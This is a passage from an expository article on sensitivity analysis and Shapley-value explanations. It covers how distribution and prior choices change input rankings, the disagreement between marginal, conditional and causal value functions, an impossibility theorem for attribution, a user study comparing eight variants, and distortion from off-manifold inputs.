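Model settings that fit past data equally well can still give different predictions about the future, which modellers call *equifinality*. Suppose two parameters, X₁ and X₂, are independent and uniform on [−1, 1], and a perfect observation shows that X₁ + X₂ = 0. If we want to predict 2X₁ + X₂, the observation reduces the variance from 5/3 to 1/3. If we want to predict X₁ − X₂, it increases the variance from 2/3 to 4/3, because the two parameters must now have opposite signs. Carslaw and colleagues cite a real case involving aerosols, small particles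 that affect how much sunlight the Earth reflects. Even arbitrarily precise aerosol measurements barely reduced the uncertainty about the aerosols' effect on the planet's energy balance, although the same uncertain parameters influenced both.

History matching can also make independent inputs dependent. In the toy example, the parameters began as independent, but X₂ is always −X₁ in the settings that survive. An analyst who computes Sobol' indices after history matching therefore can't read them as shares of variance.

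Ensembles can also show how unusual a single tuned model is. *Climate sensitivity* is the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. Carslaw and colleagues describe the MIROC3 model, whose plausible variants had sensitivities between 4 and 10 °C. Its developers submitted a version at the low end to an international comparison, and readers of that comparison could not see the other variants.

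### When the ranking changes

Paleari and Confalonieri (2016), in *Sensitivity analysis of a sensitivity analysis*, used WARM, a model of rice growth, to test how often a different but equally defensible distribution would change the conclusions. They took parameter values from the published literature and computed jackknife statistics, which show how much a mean or standard deviation changes when one value is left out. They used these statistics to generate many alternative parameter distributions, similar to those other researchers might have reached by consulting different papers, and ran a full Sobol' analysis for each.

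The two most important parameters swapped places in 22% of cases. That figure depends on how much the literature values vary, and a swap matters less if the two indices are nearly equal. But WARM's sensitivities usually change little from one set of conditions to another, which makes it a hard test of the argument that the choice of distribution matters. The choice mattered most for parameters with nonlinear effects or interactions, as the formulas would suggest.

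Zolles and Born (2021), in *Sensitivity of the Greenland surface mass and energy balance*, found a larger reversal using a model that calculates how much snow and ice the surface of the Greenland ice sheet gains or loses each year. They varied nine of the model's parameters in 11,000 runs under the present-day climate and 5,500 runs under the climate at the peak of the last ice age, about 21,000 years ago. The region's average temperature was −11 °C in the present-day climate and −24 °C in the ice-age climate.

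One of the nine parameters was a switch for the *latent heat flux*, the heat and water vapour that the surface exchanges with the air when ice turns to vapour or vapour condenses. In the present climate, the switch had little effect on the total for the ice sheet, although it mattered in the cold interior. The main source of uncertainty was the emissivity of the air, which determines how much heat the air radiates to the surface and had a total index of about 0.8 below 1,000 m. In the glacial climate, the switch had an index above 0.4 in most places and was the most influential parameter over large parts of the ice sheet. There was hardly any melting, so the direct loss of ice to vapour became a much larger part of the balance. Zolles and Born warn that the glacial ensemble was barely big enough for the method, so the exact indices are less certain than the change in ranking.

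The two ensembles used almost identical parameter ranges but different weather data, which each ensemble held fixed. Someone who saw only the present-day results might reasonably remove the latent heat flux from the model to save time, and the model would then simulate the ice age incorrectly. An analyst therefore needs to report the fixed inputs as well as the distributions of those that varied.

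The ranges still affected the ranking within each climate. Zolles and Born let emissivity vary from 0.6 to 0.9, which at −10 °C changes the incoming heat by 80 watts per square metre. Lowering the snow's reflectivity from 0.9 to 0.6, an equally wide range, adds only 40. If the model were linear, emissivity would contribute four times as much variance, and halving its range would make the two contributions equal. The model is not linear, but Zolles and Born acknowledge that the choice of ranges is subjective and affects the indices. They used a single emissivity for the whole ice sheet, although values from 0.6 to 0.9 may occur at the same time in different regions.

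### The dispute over uniform priors

Climate scientists have argued about whether choosing a uniform distribution avoids subjective judgement when they estimate climate sensitivity from observations. In a Bayesian analysis, the researcher starts with a *prior*, a distribution over the possible sensitivities, and multiplies it by the *likelihood*, the probability of the observations at each sensitivity. Rescaling the product gives the *posterior*. *Constraining climate forecasts* (Frame, Booth and colleagues, 2005) drew attention to the role of these prior assumptions. Most studies that stated a prior made it uniform in sensitivity, and some researchers defended this as an expression of ignorance.

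In *Bayesian deconstruction of climate sensitivity estimates using simple models*, Annan and Hargreaves (2020) reply that no prior expresses pure ignorance. Their main example is the *feedback parameter* λ, the extra heat the Earth sheds for each degree of warming, which equals 3.7/S, where S is the sensitivity. A researcher could just as well claim ignorance about λ and make the prior uniform in λ. Annan and Hargreaves use a range of 0.37 to 10 for both quantities, so the prior uniform in S and the prior uniform in λ cover the same sensitivities. They also try a half-Cauchy prior, which puts half its probability above 5 °C and has a long upper tail. The probabilities below are calculated from the priors alone, without any observations.

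| Prior | Sensitivity below 1 °C | Sensitivity above 6 °C |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform in sensitivity | 7% | 42% |
| Uniform in feedback | 65% | 3% |
| Half-Cauchy | 13% | 44% |

A prior that is uniform in λ has a density proportional to 1/S² in terms of sensitivity S. Compared with the prior that is uniform in S, it makes a sensitivity of 6 °C nine times less likely relative to 2 °C. Both analyses use the same likelihood, so this factor of nine remains in the posterior whatever the observations are. Precise observations can make it unimportant by ruling out 6 °C almost completely.

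Researchers also choose the prior's upper limit. Annan and Hargreaves say that 10 °C is the most common limit for sensitivity but that it is hard to justify. Without a limit, a uniform prior can produce a posterior with an infinite total, which isn't a probability distribution.

Researchers can also use a uniform prior without noticing. In an example from Annan and Hargreaves, a man drops a stone from head height and a stopwatch records a fall of 0.60 seconds, with a standard error of 0.25 seconds. If we read this directly as a probability distribution for the true time, there is a 16% chance that the man is less than 60 cm tall. That reading amounts to a uniform prior on the fall time and ignores what we know about men's heights. Annan and Hargreaves found that informal climate estimates of this kind often came close to a proper analysis with a reasonable prior. They still prefer an explicit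 prior, because other researchers can then change it and see how the result changes.

This dispute is about inferring an unknown quantity from observations, whereas a sensitivity analysis measures how a model responds to a distribution that the analyst supplies, but the choice of scale matters in both. Suppose a model's output is S plus an independent term with variance 4. If S is uniform from 0.37 to 10, its variance is 7.7 and it accounts for 66% of the output variance. If λ is uniform over the same range, the variance of S is only 2.1 and its share is 34%, so the other term ranks first. The choice of distribution matters more in a sensitivity analysis, because there is no likelihood to correct a poor one unless the analyst adds a step such as history matching.

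### Finding the worst small change

Paleari and Confalonieri could afford a new Sobol' analysis for every distribution because a rice model runs quickly. For slower models, Hart and Gremaud developed the test of robustness that reuses existing runs. They treat the total index as a function of the entire input density and differentiate it, much as one would differentiate an ordinary function to find its direction of steepest change. The test works like this:

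1. Estimate the total indices as usual, and keep every input and output.
2. Divide the input space into M boxes. A regression tree, which splits the space where the output changes most, can do this while keeping at least 50 samples in each box.
3. For each box i, estimate dᵢ, the rate at which the index changes as the density in that box rises.
4. Find the small change to the density that moves the index most.
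5. Reweight the existing runs to match the new density, and compute all the indices again.

The fourth step looks difficult, but it has a simple solution. If the density in box i changes by aᵢ, the index changes by approximately:

a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + a_M d_M

The density can't go below zero, so Hart and Gremaud limit the size of each aᵢ to bᵢ, the lowest density in that box. They can then maximise each term separately by raising the density by bᵢ where dᵢ is positive and lowering it by bᵢ where dᵢ is negative. A scaling factor δ between −1 and 1 sets the size and direction of the overall change, and they rescale the resulting density so that the probabilities add up to 1.

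In the fifth step, each run gets a weight equal to the new density divided by the old one at the run's inputs. A run in a region that has become twice as likely counts twice. Large weights make the estimate noisier because a few runs dominate the average. Hart and Gremaud therefore try about 60 values of δ and accept only those that increase the relative sampling error by no more than half.

In the earlier model f = 2X₁ + X₂, X₂ has a total index of 0.20 if both inputs are uniform on [−1, 1]. We can split each input's range into an inner half, from −0.5 to 0.5, and an outer half, then raise the index of X₂ by making its outer values more likely and those of X₁ less likely. If the outer half of X₂ and the inner half of X₁ get a weight of 1.5 and the other halves get 0.5, the variance of X₂ rises from 0.33 to 0.46 and that of X₁ falls from 0.33 to 0.21. The index of X₂ is then 0.46/(4 × 0.21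 + 0.46), or about 0.35, so X₁ still ranks first.

This example changes the two inputs separately and keeps them independent. Hart and Gremaud developed that variant for cases where analysts trust the independence of the inputs but not the shapes of their distributions. They tried it on a model of a pollutant spreading through a moving fluid, with nine inputs that could each vary by 30% either side of a best estimate. The strength of the pollution source had the largest total index under the original uniform distributions. One reweighting made it by far the most important input, while the opposite reweighting dropped it to fifth. Three other inputs had little influence throughout, so an analyst could hold them constant with some confidence.

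The original version changes the joint density, so it can make independent inputs dependent. It suits an analyst who assumed independence only for lack of better information. If the inputs really are independent, it may include combinations that never occur and produce overly pessimistic results.

Both versions can miss a serious problem. The derivative finds the worst change close to the starting distribution, but a larger change in another direction could be worse. More importantly, reweighting can't assess regions that the original runs never sampled. Reweighting runs with X₂ on [−1, 1] could not have revealed the reversed ranking that appeared when its range widened to [−3, 3] and its variance rose to 3. The weights can raise the variance of X₂ to at most 1, by splitting equally between −1 and 1. The outputs at X₂ = 3 are also unknown, because the original runs didn't include that value.

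If the range itself is uncertain, Hart and Gremaud suggest treating its endpoints as random. In one example, the lower end falls between 0 and 0.1 and the upper end between 0.9 and 1. The samples then cover the widest plausible range, and researchers can reweight them to see what would happen with a narrower one. Starting with too wide a range is therefore safer, because narrowing it later requires only new weights, while widening it requires new runs. However, a wider range may put more runs at implausible settings, leaving fewer to support the estimates that matter.

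## What to put in place of a missing feature

An explanation of one prediction has to keep some features at the person's actual values and treat the rest as missing, whereas a sensitivity analysis lets every input vary at once. Most models can't run with missing inputs, so the analyst chooses a *value function*, v(S), which gives an output when only the features in the set S are known. Sarpong and Commey say this is often the most consequential choice in a Shapley explanation.

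### Where the distribution enters the formula

Lloyd Shapley published his rule in 1953 as a way to divide a payoff among the players of a cooperative game. For a model with d features, it gives feature i the attribution:

φᵢ = Σ w(S) × [v(S and i) − v(S)], with w(S) = |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!

The sum runs over every set S that leaves out feature i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The square bracket is the change in output when feature i joins the known features. The weight w(S) is the share of all possible orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i. With two features, the formula for x₁ is short:

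φ₁ = ½[v(x₁) − v(none)] + ½[v(x₁, x₂) − v(x₂)]

The weights depend only on the number of features, so the perturbation distribution affects the attributions only through v. Once every feature is known, v equals the prediction f(x) under any distribution, so the attributions always add up to f(x) − v(none).

Shapley's rule is the only one that satisfies four axioms: the contributions add up to the total, a player who never changes the payoff gets nothing, interchangeable players get equal amounts, and the contributions for a sum of two games are the sums of the contributions for each game. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, point out that the axioms apply to the value function v, which need not inherit the properties of the model f. People often cite the rule's uniqueness as a reason to trust Shapley explanations, but the values are unique only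 for a given value function, and there are many value functions.

### Five value functions

In the table, x_S stands for the known values and R for the remaining features. X is a person drawn at random from the data.

| Choice | v(S) | Where the missing values come from |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline | f(x_S, b_R) | One chosen input, b |
| Uniform | E[f(x_S, U_R)] | A uniform draw over a chosen range for each feature |
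| Marginal | E[f(x_S, X_R)] | One random person, who supplies all the missing values |
| Product of marginals | E[f(x_S, X′_R)] | A different random person for each missing value |
| Conditional | E[f(X) given X_S = x_S] | People who share the known values |

Marginal replacement and the product of marginals are easy to confuse. Both draw the missing features without regard to the values of the known ones, but only marginal replacement preserves the dependence among the missing features. Sundararajan and Najmi give an example with f = x₁x₂, where the two binary features are always equal and are 1 half the time. When both features are missing, marginal replacement draws (0, 0) or (1, 1), and the average output is 0.5. The product of marginals also draws (0, 1) and (1, 0), which lowers the average to 0.25. At the point (1, 1), each feature gets an attribution of 0.25 under marginal replacement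 and 0.375 under the product of marginals.

Different names for these choices add to the confusion, with many papers calling marginal replacement "interventional" and conditional replacement "observational" or "on-manifold". When Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced the SHAP software in 2017, they defined its attributions with the conditional value function. That function is hard to compute, so they assumed that features were independent and approximated it with marginal replacement. Later researchers had to decide whether to correct this approximation or adopt it as the better definition.

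### Credit for a feature the model ignores

A simple example of the difference is the model f = x₁, which ignores x₂. Suppose both features are standard normal with a correlation of 0.8, and the person has x₁ = x₂ = 1. The prediction is 1 and the average output is 0, so each method has to divide a total of 1 between the two features.

Under marginal replacement, knowing x₂ does nothing, because the method draws x₁ as if x₂ were unknown. The values are v(none) = 0, v(x₁) = 1, v(x₂) = 0 and v(x₁, x₂) = 1, which give:

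- x₁: ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 0) = **1**
- x₂: ½(0 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = **0**

Under conditional replacement, people with x₂ = 1 have an average x₁ of 0.8. So v(x₂) is 0.8 instead of 0, and the other three values stay the same:

- x₁: ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 0.8) = **0.6**
- x₂: ½(0.8 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = **0.4**

The model ignores x₂, yet x₂ gets 40% of the credit. The other three choices in the table all give x₂ 0, because the values they draw for x₁ don't depend on x₂. The credit for x₁ can still differ among them. It is 1 with a baseline of (0, 0) and −1 with a baseline of (2, 0).

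Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, derives the conditional attributions for any linear model with two standardised features. For f = x₁, they are x₁ − 0.4x₂ for x₁ and 0.4x₂ for x₂. A person at (0, 1) therefore gets attributions of −0.4 for x₁ and +0.4 for x₂, even though their prediction is 0, exactly the average.

Conditional attributions also depend on which features the analyst includes in the explanation. If the analyst explains f = x₁ with x₁ alone, x₁ gets an attribution of 1. Adding x₂, which f does not use, reduces this to 0.6. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, found the same effect in health survey data from 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. When they added body mass index to the explanation, it received credit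 although the model did not use it, and the other features' attributions shrank.

### Shapley effects

Sensitivity analysts have a global counterpart, which divides the output variance instead of one prediction. *Shapley effects* use the same formula with this value function:

c(S) = Var(E[f | X_S]) / Var(f)

This is the first-order index of the features in S as a group. In the running example, c(x₁) is 1, c(x₂) is 0.8² = 0.64, and the two features together have a value of 1. The Shapley effect of x₁ is ½ × 1 + ½ × (1 − 0.64) = 0.68, and that of x₂ is ½ × 0.64 = 0.32.

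Art Owen proposed Shapley effects in 2014 for independent inputs, and Song and colleagues extended them to dependent inputs in 2016. *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs* (Owen and Prieur, 2016) argued that they avoid the negative indices of the generalised functional ANOVA and its restrictions on the input distribution. Shapley effects also always add up to 1, whereas the first-order indices in this example add up to 1.64 and the total indices to 0.36.

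Shapley effects are safer than total indices for deciding which inputs to hold constant. As the correlation between two inputs approaches 1, both Shapley effects approach ½, while both total indices fall to zero. However, an input can have a large Shapley effect even if the model doesn't use it.

When inputs are independent, Shapley effects split each interaction equally among the inputs involved. For the product X₁X₂ with both means at 0, each input has a Shapley effect of ½ and a total index of 1. Iooss and Prieur note that with independent inputs, a Shapley effect always lies between the first-order and total indices. When inputs are dependent, it can fall outside that range. Here x₁ has a Shapley effect of 0.68, below its first-order index of 1.

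The global result can be computed from the local ones. The conditional attribution of x₂ is 0.4x₂ for each person. If we multiply it by that person's output, x₁, and average over the population, we get 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, which is the Shapley effect of x₂. Averaging the attributions alone would give 0 because positive and negative values cancel.

### The case for marginal replacement

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, base their argument on the difference between setting a value and learning it. They separate a person's real features from the numbers entered into the model. For the model f = x₁, if an auditor enters x₂ = 1 and draws x₁ from the population as usual, the average output stays at 0. If the auditor instead learns that a real person has x₂ = 1, the expected output rises to 0.8. The increase comes from the correlation between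 x₁ and x₂ in the population, since the model never reads x₂.

The numbers entered into a model cause its output, because the program computes the output from them. This is true however the real features affect one another. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, do(x_S) means setting the inputs in S to the values x_S. Janzing and colleagues show that:

E[f | do(x_S)] = E[f(x_S, X_R)]

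The right-hand side is the marginal value function. On this view, the SHAP software was already computing the right quantity, and approximating the conditional definition more closely would make the software worse.

Sundararajan and Najmi also found unwanted credit in a model trained on real data. Their linear model, trained on 442 diabetes patients, used only three of the ten available features, but conditional replacement gave nonzero attributions to the other seven. This was partly an estimation problem. If no two patients share an exact value, matching on any feature leaves only the patient's own record, and every feature gets the same attribution regardless of the model.

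Conditional replacement can also distort the attribution of a feature that the model does use, even when the distribution is known exactly. Sundararajan and Najmi give the model f = 100x + y, with two binary features and three equally common combinations: (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1). For a person with x = 1, the attributions of y are:

| | y = 0 | y = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 16.1 | −7.9 |
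| Marginal | −0.67 | 0.33 |

Raising y always raises the output, yet it lowers y's conditional attribution from 16.1 to −7.9. Everyone with y = 0 in this population has x = 1, so learning that y = 0 raises the expected output. Someone who read these attributions as a description of the function would get the direction of y's effect wrong.

### The case for conditional replacement

The usual objection to marginal replacement is that it runs the model on off-manifold inputs. Kjersti Aas and colleagues made an early case for conditional replacement, arguing that marginal attributions can be incorrect when features are highly correlated. *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) adds an argument that would hold even if the model gave sensible outputs for every input.

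Suppose x₁ and x₂ are always equal, like a height in centimetres and the same height converted from inches. The models f = x₁, f = x₂ and f = (x₁ + x₂)/2 then make the same prediction for every real person. At (1, 1), marginal replacement gives the explanations (1, 0), (0, 1) and (½, ½) respectively. Conditional replacement gives (½, ½) for all three, because it runs the models only on inputs where their predictions are equal. In Frye and colleagues' view, the marginal explanation depends on an arbitrary choice of how to write the model.

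Researchers demonstrated the practical risk with US census data. They trained a neural network to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The new model made the same prediction as the old one for 98.5% of the data, but its global marginal attribution for sex fell to zero, while the conditional attributions remained similar. A company could use the same trick to make a biased model pass an audit.

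The zero correctly showed that the penalty had removed the model's direct dependence on the sex entry, but an auditor would be wrong to take it as evidence that the predictions had changed. Conditional replacement can't show whether a company has stopped using sex as an input, because it gives the same explanation for any two models that agree on the data. An auditor may need to know both whether the model uses sex as an input and whether its predictions have changed.

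Frye and colleagues also interpret conditional attributions as measures of how informative each feature is. This holds if a model predicts the true probability of an outcome, because v(S) is then the probability of that outcome given only the features in S. They tested this interpretation on survey data by predicting LSD use from the use of ten other drugs. They trained a separate model for each of the 1,024 subsets of these features and calculated how much accuracy each feature added. The results, which required no artificial inputs, agreed with the conditional attributions from a single model.

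### True to the model or true to the data

Chen and colleagues argue that the right choice depends on the application. Marginal replacement, which they say is "true to the model", suits questions about how a particular model works, and conditional replacement, which is "true to the data", those about the process that produced the data. They illustrate each with an experiment.

For the model side, they trained a logistic regression to predict loan defaults. They ranked each applicant's features by attribution, then moved up to ten of them to the population mean, one at a time. Predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking. This result was almost inevitable because a feature's marginal attribution in a linear model is its coefficient times its distance from the mean, which is exactly how much the log odds of default change when the feature moves to the mean. The experiment illustrates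 what marginal attributions measure but gives little independent evidence that they help applicants.

For the data side, they used the activity of 1,000 genes in patients with leukaemia. They simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of the genes and fitted a *lasso*, a linear model that tends to keep one feature from a correlated group and drop the rest. Ranking genes by conditional attribution recovered more of the 40 than ranking by marginal attribution. A biologist looking for candidates for further tests would rather have all the correlated genes than just the one the lasso happened to keep.

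When Chen and colleagues fitted an *elastic net*, a linear model that spreads its weight across correlated features, marginal attributions spread credit across those features too. So someone who wants to learn about the data may be able to choose a suitable model instead of a different value function.

Their distinction settles many cases, but it hasn't ended the dispute. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the conditional version standard and doesn't consider the marginal one. Yet according to *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025), KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP, a faster method for decision trees, typically compute marginal attributions.

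Computation time helps explain this. Marzouk and colleagues study how the time needed to compute exact attributions grows with problem size. For decision trees and linear regression, when the distribution is a stored dataset, fixed-baseline and marginal attributions take polynomial time, which is usually manageable. Conditional attributions are *NP-hard*, so computer scientists expect that no efficient exact algorithm exists. For neural networks, even fixed-baseline attributions are hard to compute exactly.

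A different advantage of a fixed baseline is that the analyst can choose it to suit the question. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest that an explanation for a rejected loan applicant could use a baseline with the applicant's own age. Age then gets an attribution of zero, and the explanation covers only features the applicant could change. They also prove that fixed-baseline Shapley values are the only ones that satisfy a list of axioms about the model itself, but the axioms don't determine which baseline to use.

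### Adding causal knowledge

Marginal replacement ignores any effect that one feature has on another, while conditional replacement uses every correlation whatever its cause. Tom Heskes and colleagues propose a third option in *Causal Shapley Values* (2020). Their value function is the model's average output after an intervention on the real features, which may also change other features. If education affects income, for example, changing someone's education also changes the income the model receives.

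This requires knowing, or assuming, which features affect which. In the running example, suppose x₂ causes x₁. Setting x₂ to 1 then raises the average of x₁ to 0.8, and the causal attributions are 0.6 and 0.4. If x₁ causes x₂ instead, setting x₂ does not change x₁, and the attributions are 1 and 0. The same is true if a third factor causes both. The method can also separate direct from indirect effects, and in the first case the 0.4 for x₂ is entirely indirect.

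*Asymmetric Shapley values*, which Frye developed with other colleagues, use causal knowledge differently, by counting only orderings in which causes come before their effects. A cause therefore gets credit for everything that follows from it.

| Method | x₁ causes x₂ | x₂ causes x₁ |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Conditional | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.6, 0.4) |
| Causal | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.4) |
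| Asymmetric | (1, 0) | (0.2, 0.8) |

Rozenfeld uses the asymmetric values, (1, 0) and (0.2, 0.8), to argue against conditional replacement. Their average is (0.6, 0.4), the conditional result, so he concludes that conditional attributions rest on the hidden assumption that each feature causes the other, and are therefore unsound. The arithmetic is correct, but a Shapley value with two features is always an average over two orderings. The conditional values imply causation only if someone reads them causally, and a person who wants to know how informative x₂ is about the output makes no such assumption.

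In *Shapley Flow*, Wang, Wiens and Lundberg (2021) trace the dispute to different ideas of where the model begins. In their example, the season affects whether it rains and whether a sprinkler is on, and both affect whether the pavement is wet. A model predicts slipperiness using only the sprinkler and the wet pavement. Marginal replacement gives the season no credit, because it treats only the code as the model. Asymmetric Shapley values give the season all the credit, as if the weather and the sprinkler were part of the model. Causal Shapley values divide the credit, but Wang and colleagues object that a feature can then lose importance just because someone added one of its effects to the list of features.

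One solution is to give credit to the arrows of the causal diagram instead of the features. For example, the arrow from season to sprinkler and the arrow from sprinkler to prediction each get their own number, so readers can see direct and indirect effects together. The accuracy of the result depends on the diagram, and for many datasets nobody knows the correct one.

### What the impossibility theorem proves

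Many people read an attribution as a guide to what would happen if a feature changed a little. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, proved that for a large class of methods, such inferences can be no better than random guessing. The theorem assumes that the method has two properties:

- It is *complete*, meaning that the attributions add up to the prediction minus the average output.
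- It is *linear*, meaning that if the model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the attribution its own function would get alone.

The theorem also assumes that the models under study can behave differently in different regions, as neural networks can. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* gives SHAP and Integrated Gradients as examples of complete and linear methods. Integrated Gradients adds up a model's slopes between a baseline and the input.

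A one-feature example shows how the proof works. Suppose x is uniform on [0, 1] and a person has x = 0.75. Model A is f = x. Model B is 0 until x = 0.25, rises linearly to 1 at x = 0.5, then falls linearly to 0.5 at x = 1. Both models predict 0.75 for this person and have an average output of 0.5, so any complete method must give x an attribution of 0.25 in both cases. But a small increase in x raises the output of model A and lowers that of model B.

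Someone who sees only the 0.25 has to make the same guess for both models. If they guess "rises" with probability p, they are right about model A with probability p and about model B with probability 1 − p, so they do no better overall than a coin toss. The general proof also fixes any desired behaviour near the person, then adjusts the model elsewhere until the attribution takes the required value. More draws from the perturbation distribution can't help, because 0.25 is already exact.

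The theorem is a worst-case result. It proves that models like A and B exist, but it doesn't show how often trained models resemble them. An attribution can still correctly explain why a prediction differs from the average. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) considers the result unsurprising because it amounts to saying that a simple linear summary can't capture a very complicated function. This is a fair comment on the mathematics but less fair about practice, where people use these summaries to decide what to change.

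The theorem shows that methods satisfying two reasonable requirements can still fail at a common task. Sarpong and Commey incorrectly describe it as proof that no method can satisfy a small set of such requirements.

Conditional attributions are not linear in this sense when features are correlated. For f = x₁, linearity would require x₂ to get an attribution of zero, but its conditional attribution is 0.4, so the theorem as stated doesn't cover this method. Conditional attributions are still no safer for this purpose, because they equal marginal attributions when features are independent, and in the one-feature example they give both models the same 0.25.

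### Eight versions tested on people

These arguments don't establish whether the choice of value function matters to the people who read explanations. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, April 2026), a study from the fraud-detection company Feedzai, tested this. It compared eight versions of Shapley values on five datasets, which covered maternal health, income, two kinds of credit risk and card fraud. The 37 participants, five of them professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 case reviews.

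Each participant saw a case with the model's risk score. Most cases also had a bar chart of the four largest attributions with short written reasons, but some had no explanation, for comparison. The layout never changed. Participants decided whether the case was a risk, rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong, and said whether the explanation was clear or confusing.

Six of the versions used the five value functions above, with the fixed baseline set once to zero and once to the mean. A *counterfactual* version drew replacement values from altered cases that would get a different prediction. A *filtered* version used only background cases whose outputs fell in a chosen range, much like comparing a rejected applicant with accepted ones.

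The table gives odds ratios adjusted for case difficulty and participant experience. The baseline for accuracy and confidence is no explanation, and the baseline for clarity is the average explanation. A ratio of 1 means no difference from the baseline.

| Version | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero baseline | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 |
| Mean baseline | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 |
| Uniform | 0.84 | 1.02 | 0.79 |
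| Marginal | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
| Product of marginals | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
| Conditional | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |
| Counterfactual | 1.02 | 1.55 | 1.25 |
| Filtered | 0.79 | 1.30 | 0.68 |

If the average explanation had a 50% chance of a "clear" rating, an odds ratio of 1.52 would raise the chance to about 60%, and an odds ratio of 0.57 would lower it to about 36%. The product of marginals did best on clarity, even though it produces the least realistic combinations of feature values among the three versions that draw on the whole dataset. But its lead over ordinary marginal replacement is small enough to be due to chance.

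Conditional replacement raised confidence the most but left accuracy unchanged, with a ratio of 0.99. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn that such explanations could encourage people to rely on a model too readily. Their claim that explanations "consistently" increased confidence is too strong, because the confidence ratios for the uniform and marginal versions are well within sampling error of 1.

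No version of the explanation reliably changed participants' accuracy, but moderate effects are still possible. The 95% interval for marginal replacement runs from roughly 0.5 to 1.1, so this method could be harmless or noticeably harmful. Participants were much less accurate when the model's risk score was wrong, and this effect was far larger than that of the explanation.

The study also found that common automated measures of explanation quality did not predict the participants' ratings. Participants were less confident with explanations that concentrated on a few features, although researchers often assume that such explanations are easier to use.

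To produce explanations quickly, the researchers trained a neural network to approximate each version. The network for marginal replacement agreed with a slower reference calculation on the most important feature 80% of the time, compared with only 63% for conditional replacement. Approximation error therefore affected some of the conditional explanations participants saw, and a more accurate calculation might have produced different ratings.

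## When inputs unlike the data mislead

How much off-manifold inputs distort an explanation depends on how common they are among the perturbed inputs and how the model responds to them.

### Splicing two records

Marginal replacement combines one person's values with values from other records. Mase, Owen and Seiler (2022), in *Variable importance without impossible data*, note that this can produce people who finished high school before they were born, people who live in both Idaho and Los Angeles County, and patients whose systolic blood pressure is below their diastolic pressure. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, add that testing the importance of pregnancy in a model that also uses sex means running the model on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women.

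Strong correlation makes such inputs common. Suppose two features are standard normal with a correlation of 0.9. In real records, they differ by more than 1.34 only about 0.3% of the time. Splicing makes them independent, which raises that figure to 34%.

Training does little to make the model's output sensible there. It adjusts the model to reduce its error on the training examples, and an input that never occurs adds nothing to that error. Suppose again that x₁ and x₂ are always equal, like one height in two units, and take the model:

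f = x₁ + c(x₁ − x₂)

Suppose a model predicts x₁ + c(x₁ − x₂), and the two features are equal for every real person. The term in brackets is then always zero in the training data, so the data contain no information about c. If both features average 0, marginal replacement gives them attributions of 1 + c and −c at (1, 1). These are 1 and 0 when c = 0, and 11 and −10 when c = 10. Conditional replacement gives ½ and ½ for any c. Many training methods favour small coefficients, which reduces the problem but does not remove it.

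Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, found attributions like these in a fitted model. They used the Boston Housing data (506 entries, 13 features) and a linear regression with interaction terms, which explained about 92% of the variance in test data. One entry had a market value of $8,800 and a predicted value of $6,000, but its SHAP attribution for the tax rate was $448,000. For other entries, attributions for highway access were as low as about −$400,000. These two features are strongly correlated, so the regression probably contains large opposing terms that cancel for real houses but not for spliced ones. It predicted values as low as −$1 million for some of the spliced inputs.

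Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, put a limit on how far the explanations of two similar models can diverge. Let Q be the share of changed inputs that land in a region where the two models' outputs differ by at most D. If all outputs lie between 0 and 1, the two values of v(S) can differ by at most:

D × Q + (1 − Q)

If two models agree exactly on realistic inputs, D = 0 there. The values can then differ by at most 0.05 if 95% of the changed inputs are realistic, but by as much as 0.7 if only 30% are. Conditional replacement draws only realistic inputs, so Q is 1 and the two models get the same explanation. The formula gives a worst case, and the actual difference may be smaller because two models trained the same way may extrapolate similarly.

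### A term that exists only outside the data

Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, built an example that isolates the effect. Two standard normal features have a correlation of 0.85, and the quantity to predict is x₁. They define a region that holds 99.9% of the data and a family of models:

- Inside the region, g = x₁.
- Outside it, g = x₁ + δx₂.

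When δ is 0, x₂ doesn't affect the model's output on any input. When δ is 5, x₂ has a large effect, but only on inputs that almost never occur. Both models had a test error of 0.

The attributions for a person at (1, 1) can be worked out by hand if the region is the ellipse that holds 99.9% of this normal distribution. About 16% of spliced inputs fall outside the ellipse, compared with 0.1% of real ones. With δ = 5 and x₁ = 1 known, most of the replacement values of x₂ that fall outside are below −1.04. The extra term is then large and negative, and v(x₁) drops from 1 to −0.119. With x₂ = 1 known, 15.3% of the replacement values of x₁ fall outside, each adding 5 to the output, so v(x₂) rises from 0 to 0.767. The marginal attributions are:

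- x₁: ½(−0.119 − 0) + ½(1 − 0.767) = **0.057**
- x₂: ½(0.767 − 0) + ½(1 + 0.119) = **0.943**

The table compares these with two alternatives. Taufiq and colleagues propose one of them, manifold-restricted replacement, which draws values as marginal replacement does but discards any input outside the region.

| Attributions of x₁ and x₂ at (1, 1) | δ = 0 | δ = 5 |
|---|---|---|
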